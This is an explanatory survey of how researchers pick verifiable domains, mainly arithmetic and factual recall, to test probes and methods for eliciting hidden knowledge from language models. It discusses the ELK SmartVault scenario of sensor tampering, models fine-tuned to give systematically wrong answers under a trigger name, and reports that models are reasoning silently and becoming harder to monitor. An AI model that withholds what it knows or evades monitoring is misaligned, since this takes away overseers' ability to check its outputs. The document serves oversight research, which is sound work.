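# Choosing test domains with known answers for studying hidden knowledge in language models

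## What hidden knowledge is and why tests of it need known answers

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes which text is likely to come next. It does this in many stages, each of which produces long lists of numbers called the model's internal states. A model has hidden knowledge when someone can read the answer to a question from those internal states more accurately than from the model's output. For example, a model might answer "yes" to every question on a test, while a simple statistical tool applied to its internal states separates the true cases from the false ones almost perfectly. Here, "know" and "believe" are shorthand for information that is present in the internal states and that a researcher can extract, and they imply nothing about consciousness.

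Interest in hidden knowledge comes mostly from AI safety, where researchers expect to supervise systems whose work people cannot fully check. To test whether a method for recovering hidden knowledge works, they need questions whose answers they already know. They therefore use verifiable domains, where a person can establish the right answer by calculation, lookup, proof or running a program. The choice of domain matters because a badly chosen one can make a useless method look excellent.

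### The problem of eliciting latent knowledge

The standard form of the problem comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). It describes an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that uses sensors and actuators to guard a diamond. An AI system searches over possible sequences of actions. For each sequence, a component called the predictor forecasts what the camera will show, and the system carries out whichever sequence leads to footage that people would rate as good. Many sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One of them might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would look just as reassuring.

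Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor must have represented the tampering somewhere, since otherwise it could not have forecast what a tampered camera would show. They accept that more cameras would help for a while, but do not want safety to depend on sensors keeping ahead of increasingly sophisticated plans. Instead, they propose a second output, the reporter, which shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People can train the reporter only on situations simple enough for them to be sure of the answer. The researchers hope for easy-to-hard generalization, meaning that training on easy labelled questions yields right answers on hard ones.

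Two kinds of reporter would do equally well in that training. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's model of the world into human terms. For example, if the predictor represents what occupies each point in space, the direct translator finds the diamond among those points and answers "inside the vault" or "in the robber's bag". A *human simulator* predicts what a person would conclude from the footage and gives that as its answer. The training questions are easy enough that the person's conclusion is correct, so both reporters give the same answers and training does not select for the direct translator. If the labels contain human mistakes, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces them. The two reporters give different answers only when the footage misleads people, which is when a reporter is needed. ARC identifies the core difficulty as mapping an AI's model of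 the world onto a human's.

Christiano and colleagues hold solutions to a worst-case standard, under which one plausible counterexample is enough to reject a training strategy, even if that counterexample is unlikely. Experiments on real models have the more modest aim of finding out which kind of reporter ordinary methods tend to produce. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) restate the problem for language models and judge the gap between internal knowledge and output to be an empirical fact by now. The evidence they cite includes classifiers that detect false claims from a model's hidden states. How much of that evidence holds up depends on how the tests work, and therefore on the tools they use.

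### Reading a model's internal states

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer transforms the output of the one below. The numbers a layer produces for a token are called *activations*. For example, layer 18 might produce a list of a thousand numbers for the final token of "2 + 2 = 4".

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on such activations to predict a label such as true or false. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Training it on the activations for a few thousand sums, each marked right or wrong, produces weights that give "2 + 2 = 4" a high total and "2 + 2 = 5" a low one. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, which researchers call a *truth direction* if it separates true statements from false ones.

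The usual score for a probe is *AUROC*, the chance that it ranks a random true item above a random false one. A probe that orders nine out of ten such pairs correctly has an AUROC of 0.9. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so nobody has to choose a cutoff above which the probe's output counts as "true".

Before a model answers, it computes a score for every possible next word. The *output margin* is the difference between its scores for the two possible answer words. If "YES" gets 7.2 and "NO" gets 5.1, the margin is 2.1 and the model answers YES.

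An experiment by Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, shows why the margin deserves a place beside the probe. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, a set of logical premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Of the 1,200 candidates half were valid and half were foils, false answers built to resemble the true ones. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. A linear probe, tested on logical structures absent from its training data, reached an AUROC of 0.964. That looks like a spectacular case of hidden knowledge, except that the output margin, with no probe at all, reached 0.887. Invalid conclusions did get lower margins than valid ones; every margin simply lay on the YES side of zero. Moving the cutoff raised accuracy to 81%. Only the remaining difference of 0.076 in AUROC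 required access to the model's internals. (Gekhman and colleagues had already turned the comparison of internal with output scores into a formal measure in 2025, for factual questions.)

The choice of layer matters too. In the same model, probes on the first four layers did barely better than guessing, and performance levelled off only around layer 16. So the model was computing the verdict over successive layers, and a probe on too early a layer would have missed it.

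### Contrast-Consistent Search

Ordinary probes need labels, which don't exist for questions that nobody can check. The best-known method that doesn't need them is Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS). *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced CCS, which uses the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

The method starts from *contrast pairs*, two inputs that differ only in whether the answer is given as true or as false. For the question "Is 22+59=237?" one input ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". The model processes both, and the researchers record the activations. They then subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" inputs from each "Yes" input, and do likewise for "No", so that the probe cannot succeed just by detecting the last word. A linear probe turns each activation into a probability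 of being true, which gives *p*(*x*⁺) for the "Yes" version and *p*(*x*⁻) for the "No" version. Training adjusts the probe's weights to make the following loss, averaged over *n* questions, as small as possible:

$$L_{\text{CCS}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\big[p(x_i^+)-(1-p(x_i^-))\big]^2+\min\{p(x_i^+),\,p(x_i^-)\}^2\Big)$$

The squared bracket is the consistency term, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that answered 0.5 to everything would meet that condition, so the loss also includes a confidence term, which is zero only when one of the two probabilities is zero. For a pair at 0.5 and 0.5, the confidence term is 0.25. This term would not be enough on its own, because it is also zero for a probe that gives 0 to both versions. The consistency term for that probe is 1. A pair at 0.9 and 0.1 has a total loss of only 0.01, so minimizing the loss favours probes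 that classify one version as true and the other as false.

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets. Excluding one model that had trained on most of the test material, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own outputs after correction for any bias towards one answer. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. They also put wrongly answered questions before each test question. This had little effect on most of the models, but it lowered UnifiedQA's output accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is modest evidence, from one model, that the internal signal can stay accurate when the outputs become less accurate.

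However, no term in the loss refers to truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that CCS may instead find some other prominent feature of the text. The loss also doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues tried both labellings and kept the more accurate one, which required known answers even though training did not.

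### Scoring methods for questions nobody can check

Methods like CCS are meant for questions whose answers humans can't check, but researchers need known answers to score them. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) write in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* that experiments in domains where human experts struggle are impractical, because researchers would have nothing to measure progress against.

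The usual way around this problem is *sandwiching*, which Mallen and colleagues credit to Bowman and colleagues (2022). Researchers pick a task on which the model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. Only the less capable group, or a group with some artificial handicap, may help get answers from the model. The experts grade the results at the end. The non-experts represent humanity facing a system it cannot check, and the experts provide the correct answers that humanity would lack.

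A verifiable domain makes this easy, since a calculator can replace the experts. Mallen and colleagues used addition as one of their tasks and measured its difficulty by the size of the smaller number. They trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions and tested them on the hardest quarter, whose labels they had withheld from training. Researchers also need known answers to tell a direct translator from a human simulator. That test needs questions on which the truth differs from what the overseer would believe, and the researcher has to know both.

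The handicap is still artificial. Hard sums differ from easy ones in the size of the numbers, but questions that no human can check might be different in kind, so success on hard sums doesn't guarantee success on those questions.

### Truth, belief and output

A test with an answer key scores a probe against the truth, but the researcher wants to recover what the model believes and can observe only what it outputs. These three usually coincide, and then the test cannot distinguish them. For example, if a model correctly believes that 22 + 59 = 81 and says so, a probe will give the same answer whether it tracks the truth, the model's belief or its output.

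| Internal states | Output | What is going on | Mark for a probe that reads belief | Mark for a probe that predicts the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | the model knows and answers correctly | right | right |
| yes | no | the output departs from the belief | right | wrong |
| no | no | the model is mistaken | wrong | wrong |
| no | yes | the output is right for some other reason, such as copying | wrong | right |

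Even if a probe reads a model's beliefs perfectly, it will score poorly wherever those beliefs are mistaken. Where the model's output matches its beliefs, a probe that has only learned to predict the output will score just as well as one that reads beliefs. Mallen and colleagues face this ambiguity in their own design. When researchers train a probe on examples that the model answers truthfully, the probe may have learned to find either the correct answer or the coming output, and the training data can't distinguish between the two.

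This ambiguity matters in practice because models represent both. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) reports separate probes for what models know and what they state about whether a mathematical problem is solvable. Both kinds of probe worked well above chance and found distinct directions. In every model, the statement was easier to decode than the knowledge, so a carelessly designed probe may detect what the model states instead of what it knows.

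Villuri and colleagues define their terms without referring to belief. They say a model "knows" a verdict to the degree that a linear probe can predict the *correct* verdict from its activations, and "expresses" it to the degree that the model's output predicts the correct verdict. These definitions are clear and measurable, but they use truth as a stand-in for belief, which is reasonable only where the model is usually right.

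Psychologists and statisticians use the term *construct validity* for the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. The most common threat to it is a *shortcut*, a cue other than the truth that lets a method score well on a particular test set. One of the datasets that Mallen and colleagues used asks whether one sentence contradicts another, and earlier researchers had found that words such as "not" and "never" often predicted the answer. A probe could therefore do well on that dataset by detecting negation. Villuri and colleagues checked for shortcuts by measuring a *floor*, the score reachable from simple inputs without the model's internal states. Word overlap alone gave an AUROC of 0.759 on their logic task. They also made foils by swapping two nouns within the true conclusion, so that the true and false versions had practically the same words. On those 73 foils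 the probe still reached 0.897, which is hard to explain by vocabulary.

### How hard the questions should be

If a task is too hard for the model, there is no knowledge to find. Villuri and colleagues had this problem with a maze task, in which an ant follows a list of moves on a grid and the model must judge a claim about where it ends up. On long paths, the output margin scored 0.54 and the probe 0.58, hardly better than guessing, so a probe's failure there would not have shown whether the probe works. On paths of two or three moves, there was a gap between them, with the output margin at 0.59 and the probe at 0.70.

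A task that is too easy leaves nothing hidden. On the logic task, an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family as Qwen3-0.6B had a margin AUROC of 0.980 and a probe AUROC of 0.989, leaving almost no gap for a probe to recover. A useful task lies between these extremes, where the model has worked out the answer but its output does not reliably show it.

That range moves as models improve, and lately it has moved fast. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before release, reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Some are weakening faster than AISI expected, according to the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's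 *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. At OpenAI, Wang, Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, traced such silent reasoning partly to pretraining, finding that models that are better at predicting text also reason better without writing their steps down.

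The questions suitable for testing hidden knowledge change as models improve. Two-digit sums and short logic puzzles were hard for models a few years ago, but current models mostly answer them correctly, leaving no gap between what the model knows and what it outputs unless someone has trained it to answer wrongly. Multi-step problems that used to need written working are now usable, because a current model may reach the answer within its activations alone. A difficulty setting copied from an older paper is therefore almost useless until someone has measured the new model on it.

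### Three views of what a test needs

No domain offers everything, so researchers who agree on all of this still disagree about what to give up. One view is that exact labels matter most. Villuri and colleagues found that when a model writes its answers freely and a rough rule decides which count as correct, the rule can create a false signal that a probe picks up and the usual checks don't catch. They conclude that a claim of hidden knowledge needs labels that are right by construction and an answer of one fixed word. Meeting these requirements makes the task narrow, and the model studied is often miscalibrated rather than concealing anything.

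Mallen and colleagues focus more on known concealment. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic error when the name was "Bob". For addition, the error was to accept a sum whose first digit was one too high. This deliberately creates the case in the second row of the table above, because the researchers have good reason to think the model can get the answer right and they know when its output will be wrong. However, a habit that researchers have trained into a model may not resemble one that arises by itself.

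The remaining view gives most weight to resemblance to real use. The SmartVault's owners are not asking about arithmetic, and AISI tests agents that carry out long tasks, where the important question may be whether a plan is sound or an argument is fair. Answers to such questions are harder to grade. Harris and colleagues, who were testing a training method rather than a probe, tried it on both one-digit addition and the even-handedness of political writing. They could count the errors in addition, but they had no answer key for the political articles, so they used a language model from the same family as the one that had written the training texts to grade them. They treat the political results as only directional.

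## Arithmetic: answers that can be calculated

In arithmetic, a short program can generate sums and mark each one right or wrong without error. There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ ways to pair two ten-digit numbers, so hardly any of those sums can have appeared in a model's training text. Researchers can also set the difficulty. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) varied the number of steps, from "37 + 15 = 52" to "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13", while Mallen and colleagues varied the size of the numbers. Researchers can choose how far a false answer is from the true one, for example by giving 82 instead of 81, whereas there is no such scale for an error like calling Lyon the capital of France.

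### Building a set of sums

Suppose a program writes one true statement, "347 + 286 = 633", and one false statement with the same operands, so that the operands can't be used to predict the label. The program must also choose a false result, and most of the obvious choices leak information about the label.

| False result | How the program makes it | Cue that exposes it | Share of false results exposed |
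|---|---|---|---|
| 912 | random number from 200 to 1,998 | rough size | about 89% |
| 640 | true result shifted by 1 to 10 | last digit | 90% |
| 640 | true result shifted by 1 to 10 | parity (odd or even) | 50% |
| 643 | true result shifted by exactly 10, up or down | tens digit | 50% |
| 623 | true result with the carry reversed | none short of working out the carry | – |

A random false result is usually implausibly large or small. When two three-digit numbers begin with 3 and 2, their sum must be between 500 and 698, so checking only this range is enough to reject 912.

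A wrong answer close to the true result can often be detected from its last digit. Poulis and colleagues shifted the correct result by a random amount between 1 and 10 in either direction, so that a wrong answer would not be obvious. But the last digits of the operands determine the last digit of a sum. If the operands end in 7 and 6, the sum must end in 3, so 640 is wrong. Only a shift of exactly 10 keeps the last digit, and that is 2 of the 20 possible shifts. A classifier that checked only the last digit would label 95% of a balanced set of such additions correctly, and one that checked only parity would reach 75%.

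Shifting every false result by 10 removes both cues, since 643 and 623 both end in the correct digit, 3. However, 4 + 8 in the tens column gives a 2, or a 3 with a carry, so 643 is wrong whether or not the ones column carries. 623 is the result of forgetting the carry. The best foil therefore reverses the carry, subtracting 10 where the ones column carries and adding 10 where it does not. To reject it, a model has to work out whether the ones digits add up to 10 or more. Only 45 of the 100 possible pairs of digits do, so the program should also draw equal numbers of sums with and without a carry.

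Some cues remain even then. Casting out nines, a check that compares digit sums, would expose every one of these foils, though it takes more work than the addition. The practical remedy is to score such rules on the finished test set and report the best score as a baseline.

How a model splits numbers into tokens also matters. Among the models in *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for research on internal mechanisms, Llama and GPT-2 treat a numeric answer as one token, while Qwen and Gemma split it into digits. The last token of "= 623" is therefore the whole number in Llama but only the final 3 in Qwen. A false result with more digits than the true one, such as 1,008 for 998, would also change the number of tokens in some models, so the program should discard such pairs.

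### Probes that detect wrong sums

*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025) tests whether a model's internal states show that it is about to get a sum wrong. The researchers worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, and found similar results in Microsoft's Phi-3. They had the model add pairs of three-digit numbers with sums below 1,000 and recorded its activations at the equals sign, just before the answer. Gemma was wrong on 3,329 of 319,972 sums, about 1%, and all but one of those errors affected the hundreds digit. The researchers therefore trained their probes to predict that digit, using 800 sums balanced between right and wrong answers.

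One of the probes has a circular design. It projects the activations **x** onto a plane with two learned vectors and converts the angle into a digit, as on a clock face with ten marks:

$$\theta=\operatorname{atan2}(\mathbf{w}_1^{\top}\mathbf{x},\ \mathbf{w}_2^{\top}\mathbf{x}),\qquad \hat{y}=\frac{10\,\theta}{2\pi}$$

In the pure addition task, this did about as well as a small neural network, but a linear probe that had to give the digit as a single number failed.

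Sun and colleagues trained some probes to predict the digit that Gemma would write and others to predict the true digit. In the last layers, both kinds exceeded 90% accuracy. A probe that had only learned to predict the output would get the true digit right in half of this set. A probe with 90% accuracy must therefore have found the true digit in at least 80% of the cases where Gemma was about to write a different one.

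To detect errors, the researchers ran both probes on the same activations and flagged the sum if the probes disagreed. They also trained single classifiers to predict directly whether the answer would be right. Most of these detectors were more than 90% accurate, and some approached 95%. They would be less useful in practice, because errors are rare outside a balanced set. Gemma would make about 104 errors in 10,000 ordinary sums. A detector that was right 95% of the time on both kinds of answer would flag 99 of those errors and 495 correct answers, so only one flag in six would be a real error.

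A flexible probe could also score highly on the true digit by extracting the operands from the activations and adding them itself. To check this, Sun and colleagues trained probes on layer 5 to recover the digits of the operands, with accuracies between 88% and 100%. Probes for the true sum did well only in much deeper layers, so access to the operands was not enough for a probe to compute the sum. A deeper layer may still contain a partial result that the probe completes. Sun and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind, in which the activations hold partial, noisy information about the result and the probe refines it.

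They then tested written reasoning, using the addition-only problems from GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. They put random three-digit numbers into the problems and had Gemma write each step as an equation. Detectors trained only on bare sums were about 85% accurate on these steps, nearly as good as detectors trained on the steps themselves. The equation format helped, because at the equals sign the model is doing much the same thing as in a bare sum. When Gemma wrote its steps freely, mixing words and numbers, the best detector reached 72%. The best probe for the true digit fell to 69%, while the best probe for the digit Gemma was about to write stayed at 87%.

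### How a model adds

Children learn one procedure for column addition, which works for numbers of any length. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found no such procedure in Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B or GPT-J. They used *activation patching* to find the components that affect the answer. They ran a model on a problem such as 226 − 68, replaced one component's activations with those from a different problem, and measured how much the answer changed. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons per layer in the second half of the network were enough to answer problems with any one type of operation correctly.

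Most of these neurons implement a rule of thumb. One becomes active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when the first operand is even. No single rule yields the answer, 158, but many of them raise its score slightly, and it ends up with the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They matched 91% of the important neurons to a recognizable rule. Switching off the neurons whose rules applied to a given problem reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons with other rules.

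Test designers try to remove shortcuts such as parity and rough size, but these models calculate with similar cues. For such a model, a balanced test set tests whether the cues together are precise enough to single out the right number. It doesn't separate real arithmetic from the use of cues.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, give a more orderly account. They studied Qwen3-4B, which writes numbers digit by digit, on sums of three ten-digit numbers. Their central quantity is the *carry potential* Φ, the amount that the columns to the right push into the current column. If *r*ⱼ is the sum of the digits *j* columns to the right, then

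$$\Phi=\sum_{j\ge 1}\frac{r_j}{10^{\,j}}$$

and the carry is Φ rounded down. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the ones column to 11, so the potential at the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. The carry is 1, and the hundreds digit is 1 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 6.

Wen and colleagues propose that the model has only a noisy estimate of Φ. If the noise has standard deviation σ, and δ is the part of Φ after the decimal point, the chance of a wrong carry is

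$$P(\text{error}\mid\Phi)=Q\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right)+Q\!\left(\frac{1-\delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

where *Q*(*z*) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds *z*. Errors should then cluster where Φ is close to a whole number, and they did. The formula accounted for 80% of the variation in error rates, with σ at about 0.05. At that noise level, a potential of 0.99 leads to a wrong carry about 42% of the time, 0.90 about 2% of the time and 0.50 practically never. The researchers could also change the digit that the model wrote by pushing its activations along the direction that represents the carry. Smaller pushes were enough when the model had already made a carry error.

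*Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes whether models do arithmetic with rules of thumb or with more structured, digit-by-digit mechanisms as an open question. Differences in tokenization may explain part of the disagreement. Nikankin and colleagues studied models that read a multi-digit number as one token, and they warn that models with single-digit tokens might work differently.

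### What it means to know a sum

A model can answer 347 + 286 without having stored the answer. In Llama3-8B, linear probes recovered the results of calculations with high accuracy only at the final token and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards, so earlier layers may not contain the answer. Poulis and colleagues likewise found that the truth of arithmetic statements becomes readable later than that of simple facts.

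"The model knows that 347 + 286 = 633" can mean that the answer is in the model's activations now, or that the model would get it right if asked. Hidden knowledge requires the answer to be in the activations. If a prompt leads a model to reply "NO" to every sum, the model may never do the calculation. If it doesn't, a probe that finds no answer is correct, even though the model can add.

Wrong answers are harder to classify. In Qwen3-4B, probes recovered the column sum with 98.6% accuracy and the carry with 96.8% from the same activations. Wen and colleagues used such probes to correct the model's digits, 86.3% of which were already right. Combining the decoded column sum with the true carry raised this to 96.0%, while combining the true column sum with the decoded carry raised it to only 90.5%, so the decoded carry was the weaker of the two. Replacing the model's digit with the prediction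 of a probe for the true digit corrected about 32% of the errors, a far smaller share than Sun and colleagues achieved on much easier sums. In most of these cases the model has the column sum and carry it needs but has not combined them into the right digit, so "hidden knowledge of the sum" is too strong a description.

### Unusual number bases

Memorized patterns and a general procedure give the same answers on familiar sums, but they can give different answers when the rules change. In base 9, a column carries at nine instead of ten, so 347 + 286 is 644. Someone who understands column addition can adapt to this, but patterns learned from base 10 lead to 633.

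Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, used this to test GPT-4 and three other models on two-digit addition. GPT-4's accuracy was as follows:

| Base | Direct answer | Step by step | Step by step, after 16 worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.3% | 60.2% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 23.4% | 38.6% | 88.4% |
| 10 | 100.0% | 98.2% | 99.9% |
| 11 | 38.4% | 56.5% | 86.9% |
| 16 | 63.0% | 74.0% | 88.7% |

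Wu and colleagues also asked GPT-4 which number comes next in each base, to check that it understood the instruction, and it was right at least 90% of the time. Its arithmetic was more accurate in bases 8 and 16 than in 9 and 11, although 9 and 11 are closer to 10. They attribute this to how often each base occurs in text. But GPT-4's accuracy in unusual bases was well above chance, and conditions that made base 10 harder made the others harder too. This suggests some shared skill, so they don't conclude that GPT-4 was only reciting.

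Wu and colleagues ran a similar test on programming. Python counts the items in a list from 0, and they invented a language called ThonPy that counts from 1 but is otherwise identical. When GPT-4 worked step by step, it predicted the results of 73.5% of Python programs and 24.8% of ThonPy programs. Later work changes the rules more radically. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) presents a benchmark that tests when models adapt to formal rules they are given. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) swaps the meanings of symbols such as + and −, or gives their meanings to new symbols, and tests whether models can tell if a program is valid under the new rules.

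Some newer models that write out long reasoning before they answer still have trouble with unusual bases. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight open models 32 attempts at each problem, with numbers of up to ten digits. Every model solved every base 10 addition at least once, but an average of 40% of the base 7 multiplications remained unsolved. Responses in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) show models adding in base 7 either digit by digit or by converting to base 10 and back. For 66 + 50 in base 7, conversion gives 48 + 35 = 83 in base 10, which is 146 in base 7. The answer is right, but the addition itself relies on the model's practice in base 10.

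Arithmetic in an unusual base is useful for testing hidden knowledge because the correct answer differs from the familiar one. A researcher could train a probe on base 10 sums, then switch the prompt to base 9 and test the probe on two candidate answers, 644 (correct in base 9) and 633 (correct in base 10). If the probe scored 633 higher, it would have learned to detect the familiar pattern instead of correctness under the stated rules.

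### Failed calculations and withheld answers

The main objection to arithmetic is that a wrong sum usually shows a failed calculation, not a withheld answer. Research on the mechanisms supports this. Wen and colleagues trace most errors to a noisy carry. Nikankin and colleagues found that when Llama3-8B was wrong, it still had many relevant rules of thumb, but their combined boost to the correct number was slightly weaker than when it was right. Neither account describes a model that reaches the right answer and then outputs another. Sun and colleagues' detectors are useful for catching slips, but the owner of the SmartVault needs to detect answers that the model knows and doesn't report.

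Those detectors may also respond partly to the difficulty of the sum. Anyone can calculate the carry potential from the operands alone. If Gemma's errors cluster near whole numbers as Qwen's do, a classifier could predict many of them without access to the model. Sun and colleagues compared their detectors with a baseline of 50%, the score for always giving the same verdict. A stricter baseline would be the accuracy of a classifier that receives only the operands.

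Researchers usually answer the objection by choosing sums that the model reliably gets right. Gemma answers 98.6% of three-digit additions correctly. If researchers train such a model to give wrong sums under some condition, as Mallen and colleagues did, and it then writes 533 for 347 + 286, the error is unlikely to be a slip. Slips should be even rarer if researchers avoid sums with a carry potential near a whole number.

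A claim that a model is withholding an answer concerns a particular problem, so the researcher needs evidence that the model can solve that problem, which an average over many problems doesn't provide. The researcher should ask each problem several times under normal conditions and keep only those that the model always gets right. A single wrong answer doesn't show whether the model is unable to solve a problem or would solve it on another attempt. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the smallest DeepSeek model they tried solved 8% of three-digit addition problems in base 7 on the first attempt and 98% within 32 attempts, but it solved no base 7 multiplication problems with seven or more digits in 32 attempts.

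The drawback of selecting such easy sums is that no knowledge is hidden until the researcher makes the model answer wrongly. Even then, the model might calculate the right number and alter it, or it might calculate a different number from the start. The right answer is there for a probe to find only in the first case.

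## Factual recall: answers the model has memorised

A model can work out 347 + 286 when asked, but it has to have learned who wrote an obscure novel during training. If a probe identifies the right author from the model's activations, and neither the question nor the probe's own training revealed the name, the information was already in the model before the test. Factual recall is therefore the closest match to the everyday idea of knowing something without saying it.

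Reasoning at length does little to supply a missing fact. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, asking about each in Arabic and English. When Gemma-4-12B wrote out its reasoning before answering, the share of facts it reliably got right rose only from 6.5% to 9.0% in Arabic and from 10.0% to 11.7% in English.

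Models also differ in which facts they know. Aijaz and colleagues divided the number of facts that two models both knew by the number that at least one of them knew. For models from different families, the result was between 0.16 and 0.61, while the same calculation for unknown facts gave 0.75 to 0.91. These differences may explain why a model's own states can predict its factual errors better than another model's states do. They also allow a simple check on probes. If one model knows a fact and another doesn't, a probe should find the answer only in the first. If it succeeds on both, the wording of the question probably reveals the answer.

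Hidden facts can be numbers as well as names. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) reports that a linear model, fitted to a language model's hidden states with a few dozen labelled examples, often estimated economic statistics more accurately than the language model did in its written answers, particularly for less common statistics.

### A formal measure

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, gave hidden knowledge a formal definition. They use facts that consist of a subject, a relation and an object, such as France, capital and Paris. Each question *q* has a set *A* of correct answers, which includes different ways of writing the same name, and a set *W* of plausible wrong answers of the same type. A scoring method *S* uses information from the model to give every candidate a number. The model's knowledge of the question, relative to that method, is the share of correct–incorrect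 pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

$$K_q(S)=\frac{1}{|A|\,|W|}\sum_{a\in A}\ \sum_{w\in W}\mathbb{1}\big[S(q,a)>S(q,w)\big]$$

The term in the sum is 1 when the correct answer wins and 0 otherwise, so a tie counts as a failure. The full definition also averages over different phrasings of the question.

A scoring method is *external* if it uses only the probabilities the model assigns to words, and *internal* if it can also use activations. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts when some internal method has a higher average *K* than every external method, by more than chance could explain.

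One of the researchers' examples is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus from Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma 2 9B gave the candidates these scores:

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of judging it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
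| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | **3/8 = 0.375** | **5/8 = 0.625** | **8/8 = 1** |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. "Volvo" ranked above three wrong answers when candidates were ordered by the probability of writing them, and "Volvo Buses" ranked above none. When the researchers asked Gemma to judge each candidate, "Volvo Buses" ranked above three wrong answers and tied with the fourth, "BMW Group", while "Volvo" ranked above two. The probe ranked the correct answer above the wrong one in all eight pairs.

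All the probe's scores are below 0.5, but *K*, like AUROC, depends only on how the scores rank the answers. *K* compares only answers to the same question, whereas an AUROC calculated across a whole dataset also compares answers to different questions. A probe can therefore raise the dataset-wide AUROC by giving higher scores to all answers to questions the model usually gets right, which doesn't help it rank the answers to any one question.

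The example contains a shortcut, however, because both correct answers share the word "Volvo" with the question and none of the wrong ones do. A rule that ranked candidates containing a word from the question above the others would also have a *K* of 1.

### The Inside-Out study

Gekhman and colleagues took their questions from EntityQuestions, a 2021 collection based on the public database Wikidata. They kept only four of its 24 relations: a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label and a book's author. These answers are hard to guess, unlike capitals, of which there are only about 200. Their level of detail is also clear, whereas a birthplace could be given as a city or a country.

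The main experiment used Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, with about 1,700 test questions for each. For every question, the researchers generated one answer by always taking the most probable next token, then sampled another 1,000 at random. On average, the answer listed in the database was missing from these samples for 64% of questions, so they added it. A different model, Qwen2.5 14B, judged which answers were correct.

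For the internal method, the researchers trained a linear probe on 2,000 other questions. A probe trained on a mixture of known and unknown facts might learn to detect whether the model knows the answer, which doesn't help to choose between candidates. They therefore used questions the model had answered correctly, and paired each correct answer with a wrong one sampled from the same model. They also kept the training and test facts separate, so that the probe could not learn the test answers during training.

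The probe had a higher average *K* than all three external methods for every model and every relation. On average, its *K* was 40% higher than that of the best external method, equivalent to 0.70 against 0.50. The gap was 57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral and 14% for Llama. A smaller experiment on Qwen3-32B, with 200 samples per question, found a gap of 12.5%. The best external method was always asking the model to judge each candidate. Llama's gap was small because this method worked especially well on it.

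For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In 9% of all questions, the model never generated the listed answer, but the probe still ranked it above every wrong candidate. Counting only the cases where the model also gave the listed answer a probability below 1% lowers the figure to 7.2%. Luck is unlikely to explain this, because with 100 wrong candidates, a random ranking would put the correct answer first only about 1% of the time.

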